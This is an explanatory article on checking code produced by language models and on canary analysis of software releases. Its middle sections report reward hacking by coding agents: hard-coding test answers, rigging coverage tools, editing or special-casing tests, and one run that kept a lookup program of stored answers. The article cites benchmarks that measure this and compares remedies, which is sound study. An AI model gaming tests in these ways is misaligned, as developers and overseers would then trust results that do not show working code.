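In one SciPy example, the planted fault inverts a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call with default values raises an error, and the generated test requires that error. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, generated tests enforced at least one planted fault. The exact shares are uncertain because a few pull requests account for many of the enforcing tests. For SciPy, the 95% interval runs from 8.4% to 26.2%. But in all three projects, the entire interval for enforcing tests is above the interval for revealing ones.

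Part of this difference comes from the method. The generator revised each test until it passed on the faulty code or the model ran out of turns. A test that passes on faulty code can only be weak or fault-enforcing, so the revealing tests are the ones that still failed at the end, which an ordinary tool would have discarded. The study therefore doesn't show how many faults the model would reveal if it weren't asked for passing tests. For a tool that keeps only passing tests, the table understates the problem, because between 11% and 29% of the tests that passed on the faulty code enforced the fault.

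This practice is common. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 178 publications and found that feedback from compiling and running tests helps make them executable, but its effect on the correctness of their expected results varies.

Charoosaei and colleagues chose faults that the project's tests had missed. That is reasonable for studying what happens after a faulty change gets through, but most merged changes don't contain such a fault, so the 8% to 17% is not the share of all generated tests that enforce a fault in everyday use. The faults were also artificial, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model. The researchers suspect that a stronger model, which follows instructions more closely, might produce even more enforcing tests, but they did not try one.

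They next followed 2,480 pairs, each made up of a fault and a test that enforced it, through as many as 49 later pull requests, planting the fault again in each new version of the code. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their fault. Almost all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty lines, and only seven tests began to detect their fault. This persistence is not very surprising, because a test that expects a particular output keeps passing as long as the function returns it.

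More worryingly, little else exposed the faults. The developers' own tests later caught 36% of them in SciPy, but only 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit. In practice, users would also have reported some. A deliberately harsh simulation let faults from successive pull requests accumulate in one codebase, up to 24 at a time. At the end, generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of them.

### Writing tests without seeing the code

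If the code misleads the model, a team can hide the code and give the model only the task description. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this helps with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model wrote ten programs for every task in three collections of Python problems. For each task, the researchers kept the faulty program that failed the fewest of the benchmark's tests, excluding any that failed more than half. The model then wrote tests, either in the conversation where it had written the faulty program or in a new one containing only the task description.

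Tests written in the same conversation as the code detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written in a fresh conversation without the code detected 25%. All five models did better without the code. In a related experiment, models that saw only the code did almost as badly as models that saw both the code and the description. The results differed by only 1.9 percentage points, so the description hardly mattered when the models had the code.

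Better prompting didn't solve this. When models that could see the code were told to summarise it first, reason step by step, or question their own tests, their detection stayed 13 to 16 points below that of models given only the description. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it had to question its work and 4,374 from the description. The smaller set detected more faults, although coverage was about 97% for both. Tests written from descriptions often triggered fewer faults than the others but detected more, so their advantage probably comes from better expected results. This fits the gap between triggering and detecting faults that Hamidi and colleagues found.

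Even so, the tests written from descriptions missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers had picked faults that few tests expose, but models also make mistakes when they work from a description. *Nexus* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4.1-nano write tests from the descriptions in seven benchmarks and examined the wrong ones by hand. On six benchmarks, between 80% and 91% of the wrong tests had a valid input but a wrong expected output. On the seventh, none of the errors came from the input. When the model was given inputs and asked only for the expected outputs, it got 72% right on HumanEval and 53% on a harder version.

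Unlike a fault-enforcing test, a test with a wrong expected output usually rejects correct code. For example, a model might write a test that requires three people to pay 33.33 cents each, which no function that returns whole cents can satisfy. An agent may then break a correct function to make the test pass.

*TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system that writes tests before the code, as advocates of test-driven development recommend. It then revises both in response to failures, so it constantly has to choose which to change. In most of its unsuccessful attempts, the program passes the agent's own tests but fails the held-out ones. Writing the tests first did not make them independent of the code, because the same model interpreted the task both times and could change either the tests or the code until they agreed.

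Huang and colleagues get more correct expected outputs by checking separate attempts against each other. In their system, four agents with different roles discuss the expected output, and the model then writes a trial program from the description and runs the proposed tests on it. If the program's output disagrees with a test, the test goes back for revision. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, 57.7% of GPT-4.1-mini's expected outputs were correct with this system, compared with 46.3% for the best earlier method. The trial program is a pseudo-oracle, and like any pseudo-oracle it can share mistakes with what it checks.

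There is also evidence that seeing the code can help. Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, removed the assertions from developers' tests that had exposed 36 real bugs in Java projects, then asked GPT-4o-mini and StarCoder, an older coding model, to write new ones. The models wrote assertions that failed on the faulty code and passed on the fixed code 54% of the time when given the whole faulty class, compared with 41% when they saw only the rest of the test.

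This result seems to contradict Konstantinou and colleagues because the models had a far easier job here. The developers had already found an input that triggers each bug, and the remaining test code often revealed what the test was for. One test copies a list of permitted HTML attributes, then adds an attribute called "invalidAttribute" to the original list. The name strongly suggests that the copy should not accept it. An agent testing its own new function doesn't start with such an input or hint.

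### What agents do with their own tests

Agents often write tests while they work. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 attempts by six models on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files in 84% of tasks and solved 74%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them in 2% and solved 72%. The files contained many more statements that print a value than assertions that check one, so agents seem to use them largely to find out what the code does rather than to verify it.

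The researchers then changed the prompts for four models to encourage or discourage new test files. The number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This suggests that the tests agents add themselves contribute little to the result. It doesn't show that testing is useless to them, because they could still run the projects' existing tests.

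*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software in several stages, shows that passing such tests is weak evidence that the code works. When a stage ended with the agent's own test passing, the work passed the hidden tests for the new feature only 52.7% of the time, or 24.5% if the previous stage had failed. In 367 stages the agent's last test still failed, and in 321 of these the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated to its change or older than it.

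### Tests that are meant to fail

Charoosaei and colleagues' generator repaired tests that failed, which discarded its best evidence of bugs. Meta has tried the opposite. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) distinguishes *hardening* tests, which protect a change against later mistakes, from *catching* tests, which look for a mistake in the change itself and are useful only if they fail.

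Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe how the company generates them:

1. A model reads a proposed change with its title and summary, infers what the change is for, and lists ways in which it could go wrong.
2. For each risk, it makes a faulty variant of the old code.
3. It writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the variant.
4. The system runs these tests on the proposed change and keeps the ones that fail.

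The old version is the oracle, so a failure shows only that behaviour has changed, which may be what the engineer wanted. Rules and language models therefore screen the failures, and this screening cut human review by about 70%. The method produced at least one failing test for 7.9% of the changes it examined, compared with 4.0% for a simpler version that did not try to infer the purpose of a change.

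The study covers 22,126 generated tests, including those from the methods Meta used for comparison. The team contacted engineers about 41 failures, and the engineers confirmed 8 as real faults, 4 of which would have caused serious failures in production. The rate of false alarms was high, but the engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss each one. Meta applied the method only to changes that another system had flagged as risky. Becker and colleagues do not estimate how many faults the tests missed.

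If an agent had turned a correct bill-splitter into the faulty one while trying to simplify it, a test of this kind would have used the old version's output of 34, 33, 33 as the expected result and failed on the new version. It can't help when the function is new, because there is no old behaviour to compare against.

Teams can also limit the model to the part of testing it does well, choosing inputs, and use trusted programs to determine the expected results. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) tested this approach on 41 programming problems, taking the expected results from agreement among three reference programs. The faulty solutions used in the study had all passed the official sample tests. With at most 50 inputs per problem, the agent exposed 95% of the faulty solutions that any of the compared methods had found, while the best existing generator exposed 81%. The agent's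 success depended on having trusted programs to supply the answers.

### When passing becomes the goal

Tests written by a careful person also lose value if an agent can see them and is trained or told to pass them. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a pass, and a prompt may tell the agent to continue until every test succeeds. The model may then raise its score without doing the job the score is supposed to measure, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

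Regehr has seen models leave out inconvenient benchmarks, hard-code the answers to particular tests, and rig the coverage tool. He warns that people can catch some of this only by watching the agent or inspecting its work afterwards.

Such behaviour is hard to count on ordinary benchmarks, because an agent can pass them with or without cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering tests so that they contradict the specification. For example, no correct program could pass a test that required four people splitting 100 cents to pay 26 cents each. The prompt included instructions to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so every pass meant that the agent had broken the rules.

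On tasks adapted from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in which one expected value was wrong and 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short contest problems with one wrong value. These results are for 2025 models on tasks that honest work could not pass, so they don't measure how often agents cheat on tasks they can solve.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, with models from 2025, on 154 difficult contest problems. On the 145 clearly specified problems, no agent hard-coded answers in more than 2.1% of cases. On the other nine, where the tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, the rates were 44%, 33% and 22%.

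Nine problems are too few to estimate rates precisely, but, as in ImpossibleBench, agents were more likely to exploit a test when an honest solution failed it. Over-strict tests, which OpenAI found in large numbers in SWE-bench Verified, reject correct work and may therefore also encourage agents to find another way to pass.

### The gap between visible and held-out tests

A common way to look for this behaviour is to give the agent some tests, hold others back, and compare the results:

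gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses visible and held-out tests for 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features that the specification already requires. In a database task, for instance, visible tests check joining two tables and grouping results separately, and a held-out test checks both in one query.

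The agents, which included Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code with Opus 4.6, passed nearly all the visible tests but often scored far lower on the held-out ones. The largest gap between the two scores rose from 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference implementation had fewer than 10,000 lines to 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000. Size explains only a modest part of the variation, though, since some small tasks were hard and some large ones were easy to split into parts.

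In the most striking case, which involved a C compiler, the agent wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it produced a program that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search procedure kept it because its visible score was higher. Even if an agent rarely cheats, a system that generates many programs and keeps the one with the highest score can select a program that cheats.

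Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. They call the whole gap between visible and held-out results reward hacking, on the grounds that a program that met the specification would pass both sets. This goes too far, because it counts failures to make features work together as reward hacking.

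An honest program can have a considerable gap just because the held-out tests are harder. Suppose each feature works 95% of the time, independently of the others, and a visible test needs one feature while a held-out test needs four. The program passes 95% of the visible tests but only 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the held-out ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026), another study of reward hacking, makes the general point that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of cheating.

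Claude's C Compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Its agents had not developed it against SpecBench, but they had used the GCC torture tests, which supplied 150 of the 299 held-out tests. Almost the entire gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, a weakness that The Shape of Code had also found. The tests that guided development contained only valid programs, so they gave the agents no reason to handle invalid ones.

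Other measurements have similar limits. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, eleven runs scored at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the held-out ones. One of these runs hard-coded the answers to its two visible cases, though two cases are very little to learn a task from. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports a significantly larger median gap for runs that a language model judged to be reward hacking. But the judge had seen the held-out scores, so its verdicts are not independent evidence that the gap identifies cheating.

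The cause of a large gap may not matter much to a developer deciding whether to ship the code, because the visible pass rate is a poor predictor of how the code will handle new inputs whatever the agent was trying to do. Choosing a remedy does require knowing the cause, since an agent that misunderstands how features interact needs different help from one that stores answers.

### What hiding the tests can and can't do

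Hiding all the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero in Zhong and colleagues' experiment. It also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks, because agents use test results to find their mistakes. Giving agents read-only access to the tests recovered most of that loss and prevented them from editing the tests, but they could still write code that treated the tests as special cases.

Instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating much more on short problems than on larger tasks. On short problems with contradictory tests, a strict prompt to stop and report flawed tests cut its cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On SWE-bench tasks, a similar prompt cut it from 66% to 54%. Giving the agent a formal way to stop and ask for human help lowered the rate further, to 9%, but reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. An agent needs an acceptable alternative to passing the tests, particularly when they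 may be wrong.

Showing the agent some tests and holding out others gives it feedback while reserving some independent evidence. How much the held-out tests add depends on how they differ from the visible ones. Suppose an agent sees the three bill-splitting tests from the original suite and stores their answers. A held-out test that splits 80 cents among 4 people would catch this, but the function that rounds down would still pass because 80 divides evenly by 4. Held-out tests like the visible ones can catch memorised answers, but detecting the missing cent requires a bill that doesn't divide evenly.

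Gabor and colleagues held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and saw both false alarms and misses. Some legitimate programs failed a single held-out test because they were slow or had missed an edge case. Three programs from Claude Code passed every test with a shortcut that did not solve the general problem. GPT-5 was a better detector when used as a judge to read the code. It raised one false alarm on the clearly specified problems and missed no known case, although the whole sample contained only 12 cases.

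Held-out tests also become weaker evidence that the code is correct once a developer tells the agent which ones failed and asks for another attempt, because they then start to guide the code as visible tests do.

Showing agents more tests and having them review their own work have both had mixed effects. When Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues showed agents tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. In their earlier work on speeding up code, having agents check their progress for signs of reward hacking after every improvement reduced the rate of reward hacking from 79% to 59% on one benchmark but raised it from 44% to 65% on another.

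Test results, hidden or visible, don't show whether the tested code is the code somebody asked for. In *Building to the Test* (2026), researchers asked agents for a reusable library. When the agents could use the tests while working, they put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo program and left the library unused or missing. Without the tests, they built too little of the library. A reviewer would have to check what code the demo runs.

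### Opposing oracles

A team can sometimes choose checks that remain useful even when the agent knows everything about them. In Regehr's compiler example, Codex could run both the soundness tool and the precision tool, but the two penalized opposite errors. For example, the sum of two even numbers is always even, so its last bit is certainly 0. A function that leaves this out loses precision, while one that declares every bit certain fails the soundness check.

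There was still no limit on the size of the code, and Codex wrote large functions that split the problem into many special cases. Regehr notes that a limit would be easy to add.

The bill-splitter can have opposing oracles too, if the company decides that it wants fair shares. One rule requires the shares to add up to the total, and the other requires that no two shares differ by more than a cent. Each rule alone accepts some wrong functions, but together they leave almost no choice. Let *s* be the smallest of the *n* shares and *k* the number of people who pay *s* + 1. At least one person pays *s*, so *k* is less than *n*, and the shares add up to the total only if

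total = *ns* + *k*, with 0 ≤ *k* < *n*

Division with a remainder has exactly one solution, so *s* must be the quotient and *k* the remainder. For 100 cents and 3 people, *s* is 33 and *k* is 1. Only the choice of who pays the extra cent remains open.

If the checks use fresh random bills and run where the agent can't change them, an agent that has read both rules still has no easier way to satisfy them than writing a correct function. The rules must still come from the specification. A model that derived them from the faulty function might conclude that all shares must be equal, which is true of the faulty function's output on every bill but not of a correct function's output when the bill doesn't divide evenly.

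## How canary analysis reaches a verdict

Test environments never match a live service exactly, and tests rarely cover everything users do. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's workbook on running reliable services, therefore recommends first trying a new version on a small share of real traffic. The verdict depends on whether this trial deployment, the canary, does noticeably worse than the control, which still runs the old version.

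### The steps of a release

Suppose a restaurant app gets a new version that includes the bill-splitting function. One request in five arrives before anyone has joined the table, so the number of people is zero and the function crashes on a division by zero. The old version handled these requests without trouble. A canary release would go like this:

1. A rollout tool installs the new version on a few servers and leaves the old version on the rest.
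2. The app's load balancer sends 5% of requests to the new version.
3. The monitoring system records errors, response times and other measurements separately for each version.
4. An analysis program compares the two sets of measurements.
5. If the canary is no worse, the rollout tool gives the new version more traffic and the comparison starts again. If it is worse, the tool returns the canary servers to the old version, or pauses the release and alerts an engineer.

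Google uses the same figures to show how much a canary limits the damage. A release that fails 20% of requests would cause a 20% error rate if the company installed it everywhere at once. With 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%

If detection and rollback take equally long in both cases, the canary prevents 19 out of 20 failures. This simple model assumes an even load and counts only failed requests, not other kinds of harm such as a data leak.

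A canary's small share of traffic makes a fault harder to see in service-wide measurements. If the canary receives 5% of requests and fails 20% of them, while the control fails almost none, the service-wide error rate is about 1%, which may look like an ordinary bad day. Measuring the canary and the control separately shows the difference. The measurements also have to cover the right period. If a canary runs for 30 minutes and the monitoring system reports errors per hour, the figure can include errors from before the release began.

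Google recommends running a canary in several stages. The first is small and checks for obvious problems, such as crashes and failed requests. Later stages send the new version more traffic, so subtler measurements become informative.

### A control that differs only in its version

A company could also replace the old version everywhere and compare the service before and after. This gives much weaker evidence, because time is one of the largest sources of variation in a service's measurements. Suppose the restaurant app normally fails 0.5% of requests on Sundays and 1% on Mondays, when lunch orders overload a payment provider. A harmless release on Monday morning would appear to double the error rate, and a harmful release on Sunday morning might look like an improvement if Saturday was busy. When canary and control run at the same time, the lunchtime rush affects both, so its effect largely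 cancels out in the comparison.

A before-and-after comparison also exposes every user to the new version. Google notes that this approach may detect a completely broken release sooner, but the service may take just as long to recover, and the failure affects all users until it does.

Comparing the canary with the servers already in production avoids the problem of time, but those servers may have been running for days and have full caches, while the canary starts with empty ones. It can therefore be slower for the first hour even if the new code is perfect. Kaul and Phillips, in *Introducing Kayenta*, describe the usual solution, which is to start fresh servers for the old version as well, typically three for each version, and compare only these two groups. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* adds that both groups should start at the same time, be the same size, and receive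 the same type and amount of traffic, which leaves the version as the only planned difference between them.

Netflix's ChAP, a system that deliberately breaks parts of the streaming service to see whether the rest keeps working, uses this design. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a service that runs on 180 servers. ChAP starts two copies of the service, a canary and a control, with two servers each, and randomly assigns a different 1% of users to each copy. All of a user's requests carry a label that sends them to the same copy.

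Assigning each user to one group is safer than assigning each request separately, because one response can affect the user's next request. If the canary gives a customer a wrong bill and the customer's complaint goes to the control, the fault shows up in the control's results. Even then, the two groups usually share databases and networks. A canary that overloads a shared database also slows the control, so the comparison may show no difference while the whole service gets worse. Google therefore recommends also checking metrics against absolute targets.

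### Choosing the measurements

A service may export hundreds of measurements. Google advises ranking them by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, then comparing perhaps a dozen at most. For a web service, the best are usually the share of failed requests and the response time. Google gives processor use as an example of a poor choice because it can rise without affecting anyone, and engineers soon ignore a canary that keeps failing for no good reason.

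Even failed requests need careful interpretation. A "page not found" error could mean that the new version has lost a page, or that somebody posted a mistyped link on a popular forum. Google suggests leaving such errors out of the canary analysis and having a separate program check that a known page still loads.

Netflix often relies on the number of videos that start successfully per second, which measures whether users can do what they came to do. *The Data Canary* (Amados, 2026), which describes how Netflix checks new versions of its catalogue data, reports that this number was more reliable than error rates or response times, because corrupted data doesn't always cause an error in the program that reads it. Similarly, the bill-splitter's crash on zero people raises the error rate, but a bill that is one cent short is returned as a successful response.

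### Fixed limits and comparisons

The simplest decision rule is a fixed limit, such as requiring the canary to fail fewer than 1% of requests. It needs no control and catches the crashing bill-splitter at once. But a limit loose enough for a busy Monday would also pass a release that raises the error rate from 0.1% to 0.9%, and a tighter limit would cause false alarms every lunchtime.

Comparing the canary with the control avoids this, since the control shows what is normal at that moment. *FIRE* (2026) lists four systems that make such comparisons during a limited rollout: Google's Canary Analysis Service, Kayenta, Gandalf and Conveyor. Comparisons work badly when the normal value is close to zero, because an increase from one error to three is a 200% rise but may be chance. A comparison therefore needs a rule to decide when a difference is too large to be chance.

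### How Kayenta decides

Google and Netflix released Kayenta in 2018 as an open-source tool for canary analysis. It works with Spinnaker, a system that manages software releases, and its default method is the Mann–Whitney statistical test.

The comparison pairs every measurement from the canary with every measurement from the control and counts how often the canary's is higher. If the versions behave alike, this should happen in about half the pairs. Suppose the response times are 210, 230 and 250 milliseconds for the canary and 200, 205 and 220 for the control. The canary is slower in eight of the nine pairs.

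That looks bad for the canary, but six measurements are very few. If the versions were identical, each of the 20 ways of dividing the six values between them would be equally likely. The canary would be slower in at least eight pairs in two of those 20, so chance alone would produce such a result 10% of the time. Spinnaker recommends at least 50 data points per metric. The test does not assume that the measurements follow a bell curve, which is useful because response times rarely do.

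According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, Kayenta then estimates the typical difference between canary and control and calculates a 98% confidence interval around it. It flags the metric only if the whole interval lies outside a band that extends a quarter of the estimated difference on either side of zero. For an estimated slowdown of 40 milliseconds, the band runs from −10 to 10. Kayenta would flag the metric if the interval ran from 15 to 65, but not if it ran from 5 to 75.

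This band shrinks with the estimate, so it doesn't set a minimum size for a difference that matters. A slowdown of 0.4 milliseconds with an interval from 0.15 to 0.65 would also qualify. To ignore differences this small, a team has to set a second condition, such as a slowdown of at least 20%, because by default an increase of any size is enough.

Kayenta then labels each metric "Pass", "High" or "Low". A group's score is the percentage of its metrics that passed, and the overall score is a weighted average of the group scores. As a starting configuration, Spinnaker suggests three one-hour runs with thresholds of 75 and 95. The canary stops immediately if any run scores below 75, and the release goes ahead only if the last run scores at least 95. Teams can also have a person review scores between the two thresholds.

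Averaging can hide a serious fault. If a team puts 20 metrics in one group and only the error rate fails, the score is 95 and the canary passes, even though the bill-splitter is crashing on a fifth of its requests. The team can prevent this by marking the error rate as *critical*, so that the whole score drops to zero if that metric fails badly enough.

A "Pass" means only that Kayenta found no significant difference. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response times rise by 23% when the team allows 20%, but the metric passes because the measurements fluctuate so much that the interval is wide. Noisy data therefore makes the new version more likely to pass, even though it should make engineers less confident.

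Three hours per release is also a long time for a team whose coding agents produce changes all day. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can disturb each other's measurements. A team that follows this advice could test at most eight releases a day. To ship more changes, it would have to shorten the analysis or put several changes into each release, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a problem.

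A canary configuration is software and can be wrong. Davidovich and Chamley (2019), in *Canary analysis*, recommend trying it on a version known to be good and another known to be bad, adding problems to the bad one on purpose if necessary. This applies the idea behind mutation testing to a live comparison. They also recommend comparing a version with itself, and write that this analysis should always pass. That is slightly too strict, since any statistical test occasionally flags a difference between identical versions. But frequent failures would show that the groups differ in something other than their code, or that the rule is too sensitive.

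### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Engineers don't like to wait an hour while a broken release affects users, so they run the test early and then run it again. The Mann–Whitney test allows a known rate of false alarms only if they run it once, at a time fixed in advance. Every further look gives chance another opportunity. If ten looks were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one would raise one 40% of the time, because

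1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Successive looks at a growing set of data share most of their measurements, so the real rate rises more slowly than it would if the looks were independent, but it still rises a lot. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated 100 canary tests in which both versions behaved identically. They ran a test at the 5% level after every new pair of measurements, up to 5,000 pairs, and stopped at the first alarm. The Mann–Whitney test raised a false alarm in 57 of the 100 runs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, another standard way to compare two sets of measurements, did so in 64.

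Looking 5,000 times is extreme, but the researchers, who work at Netflix, had seen developers there run Kayenta's tests repeatedly to catch problems early. Each false alarm sends someone to search for a fault that doesn't exist, and after enough false alarms people stop trusting the canary.

One remedy is to separate the emergency stop from the final verdict. ChAP uses a crude check to end an experiment early if it is clearly hurting customers, and runs Kayenta's analysis once the experiment is over. Another remedy is a *sequential test*, which accounts for the repeated looks. Spotify uses one kind, the group sequential test, for its experiments. Its *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* argues that the best kind depends on whether data arrives in batches or as a stream, and whether the team can estimate the largest sample it will need. Lindon and colleagues wanted a test that a program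 could run after every measurement.

### Comparing whole distributions

Earlier sequential tests for software releases mostly compared averages, which can hide the problems that matter most. For example, Netflix measures *play delay*, the time between pressing play and the start of the video. Suppose the delay is always 1 second with the old version, but with the new version it is 0.8 seconds for 90% of plays and 2.8 seconds for the other 10%. The average is still 1 second, even though one play in ten now takes almost three times as long to start.

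Lindon and colleagues therefore compare the whole *distribution function*, *F*(*x*), which is the share of plays that start within *x* seconds. In this example, all plays start within 2 seconds under the old version but only 90% do under the new one, a gap of 10 percentage points.

The new version counts as no worse only if, for every *x*, at least as many plays start within *x* seconds as before. Developers don't have to agree on how bad a long delay is, because a version that meets this condition is at least as good on average under any scoring in which a longer delay is never better than a shorter one. If the condition fails for some *x*, as it does here at 2 seconds, the test should raise an alarm once there is enough data. When neither higher nor lower values of a measurement are better, the same method can be used to detect any difference.

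A sample gives only an estimate of the distribution function. Around this estimate, the researchers draw a *confidence band*, which has a known probability of containing the entire true curve. Let *a* be the acceptable rate of false alarms and *n* the number of measurements in each group. For a single look, the band extends above and below each group's estimate by

*e* = √( ln(4/*a*) / (2*n*) )

The uncertainty in the difference between the two curves is the sum of both, so its band has a half-width of *r* = 2*e*. Solving for *n* gives the sample size for a chosen precision:

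*n* = 2 ln(4/*a*) / *r*²

With *a* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.1, this is 2 × 4.382 / 0.01 ≈ 876.4, so each group needs 877 measurements. The test then raises an alarm if the observed gap between the curves exceeds 10 percentage points anywhere.

This isn't quite enough for the example with the slow plays, because the observed gap may be somewhat smaller than the true gap of 10 points. Halving the width of the band makes the chance of an alarm at least 95%. Because *r* is squared in the formula, this takes four times as many plays, about 3,500 per group.

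### A band that stays valid at every look

The formula for *e* holds for one look. For continuous monitoring, Lindon and colleagues replace it with a result by Howard and Ramdas, which gives a band that contains the true curve at every sample size at once:

*e* = 0.85 × √( (ln ln(2.718*n*) + 0.8 ln(3224/*a*)) / *n* )

The probability that either group's curve ever leaves its band is at most *a*, however often anyone looks. A program can therefore check after each measurement and stop at the first alarm without increasing the risk of a false one beyond *a*. The price is a wider band. With 877 measurements per group, it extends 19 percentage points either way instead of 10. For *a* = 0.05, the two formulas give these sample sizes:

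| Half-width of the band on the difference | Measurements per group, one look | Measurements per group, any number of looks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 36 | about 120 |
| 20 points | 220 | about 790 |
| 10 points | 877 | about 3,200 |
| 5 points | 3,506 | about 13,000 |

The sequential test needs three to four times as many measurements as a single-look test for the same precision, but it doesn't require choosing the sample size in advance. If a release is so bad that the curves are more than 50 points apart, the sequential test raises an alarm after about 120 measurements per group, while a test planned with a single look at 3,506 would not give a result until it had collected them all.

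In the simulation with identical versions, the sequential test raised no false alarms in 100 runs. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The method guarantees a rate of at most 5%, however long the test runs. Because the test is conservative, it is slower to detect small regressions.

A test that stops only when it finds a problem would usually run forever on a good release, so the researchers add a rule for passing. The developers choose a tolerance, the largest difference they consider harmless, and the test ends with a pass once the band on the difference lies entirely within it. For a tolerance of 10 points, the test has to end by about 13,000 measurements per group, because by then the band is narrow enough to either exclude zero somewhere or lie entirely within the tolerance.

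A pass from the sequential test is stronger evidence than a "Pass" from Kayenta. It supports the claim that any difference in the measured distribution is smaller than the tolerance, whereas Kayenta can also return "Pass" when the data is too noisy to show a difference. The sequential test keeps running when data is noisy or scarce.

### Alarms after 65 and 11 seconds

Lindon and colleagues describe two faulty releases of Netflix's apps that the method caught with the false-alarm rate set at 1%. The first made videos slower to start, and the test raised an alarm after about 65 seconds. The confidence interval for the increase in delay was 11 to 255 milliseconds at the median and 51 to 635 milliseconds at the 75th percentile. Developers who wanted a more precise estimate could have let the test run longer without invalidating its guarantees.

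The second release contained a bug that stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device. Play delay can't reveal this, because a video that never starts has no delay to measure. The test instead compared the time between successful starts, which grew longer in the canary group, and raised an alarm after 11 seconds. Netflix's existing method, which used tests designed to analyse the data only once, would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases.

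Netflix chose to publish these two successes, so they don't show how often the method misses a regression. The speed also depends on Netflix's enormous traffic. A small service can detect disasters quickly, but not subtle problems. If the restaurant app handles 10,000 bills a day and sends 5% of them to the canary, the canary receives 500 a day and would need more than six days to reach 3,200, whatever the statistical method.

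The method for counting events also assumes that they arrive at a steady rate. That is reasonable over 11 seconds, but not for a rarely used device that needs hours of data. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, avoid the assumption by ignoring when events happen and recording only which group each one comes from. If both groups receive equal traffic and the versions are equally good, the next successful start is equally likely to come from either group at any time of day.

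The test updates the odds against this coin-flip explanation after each start and raises an alarm when they reach 1/*a*, which is 20 to 1 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the simplest version, if the first *n* starts all come from the control, the odds are 2ⁿ/(*n* + 1). They are 16 to 1 after seven such starts and about 28 to 1 after eight, so the eighth triggers the alarm. At a large streaming company, this method took less than a second to detect a bug that affected about 60% of devices.

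Even at Netflix, not every canary analysis is this fast. Amados wrote in June 2026 that the company's existing canary tools needed 30 to 60 minutes to reach statistical confidence, which was too slow for catalogue data that changes about every ten minutes. The new data canary monitors successful starts in real time and aborts at the first sign of a regression, so it is faster but provides less statistical confidence. In trials, engineers deliberately corrupted the data while about 0.2% of global traffic went through the check, and it detected the problem within 2.5 to 4 minutes. The canary had ten times as many errors as the control, so these trials give little evidence of how well the check detects milder corruption.

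### Shared services at Google and Meta

Companies with thousands of services can't expect every team to choose its own statistics. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how Google handles this centrally. The rollout tool sets up the canary and control, then requests a comparison from the service over a certain period. The service reads measurements but never changes anything in production. It needs at least five minutes of data and returns PASS, FAIL or, if it can't reach a verdict, NONE. Google left out a confidence score because each rollout tool would then need its own logic for acting on one. In 2018 the service evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day.

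The service runs a set of checks, each comparing one measurement between the two groups. One evaluation can cover several pairs of groups. For a change to a website's front end, for instance, the evaluation can also compare the back-end servers that receive requests from the canary with those that receive them from the control.

A single failed check fails the whole evaluation. This prevents good results from hiding a bad one, as they can in Kayenta's average, but it makes false alarms more likely. Twelve independent checks that each raise a false alarm 2% of the time would together fail about 22% of harmless releases. To reduce this, the service records how each check turned out in a program's earlier releases and ignores failures that are normal for that program. However, engineers who keep retrying a bad release may eventually make its behaviour look normal too.

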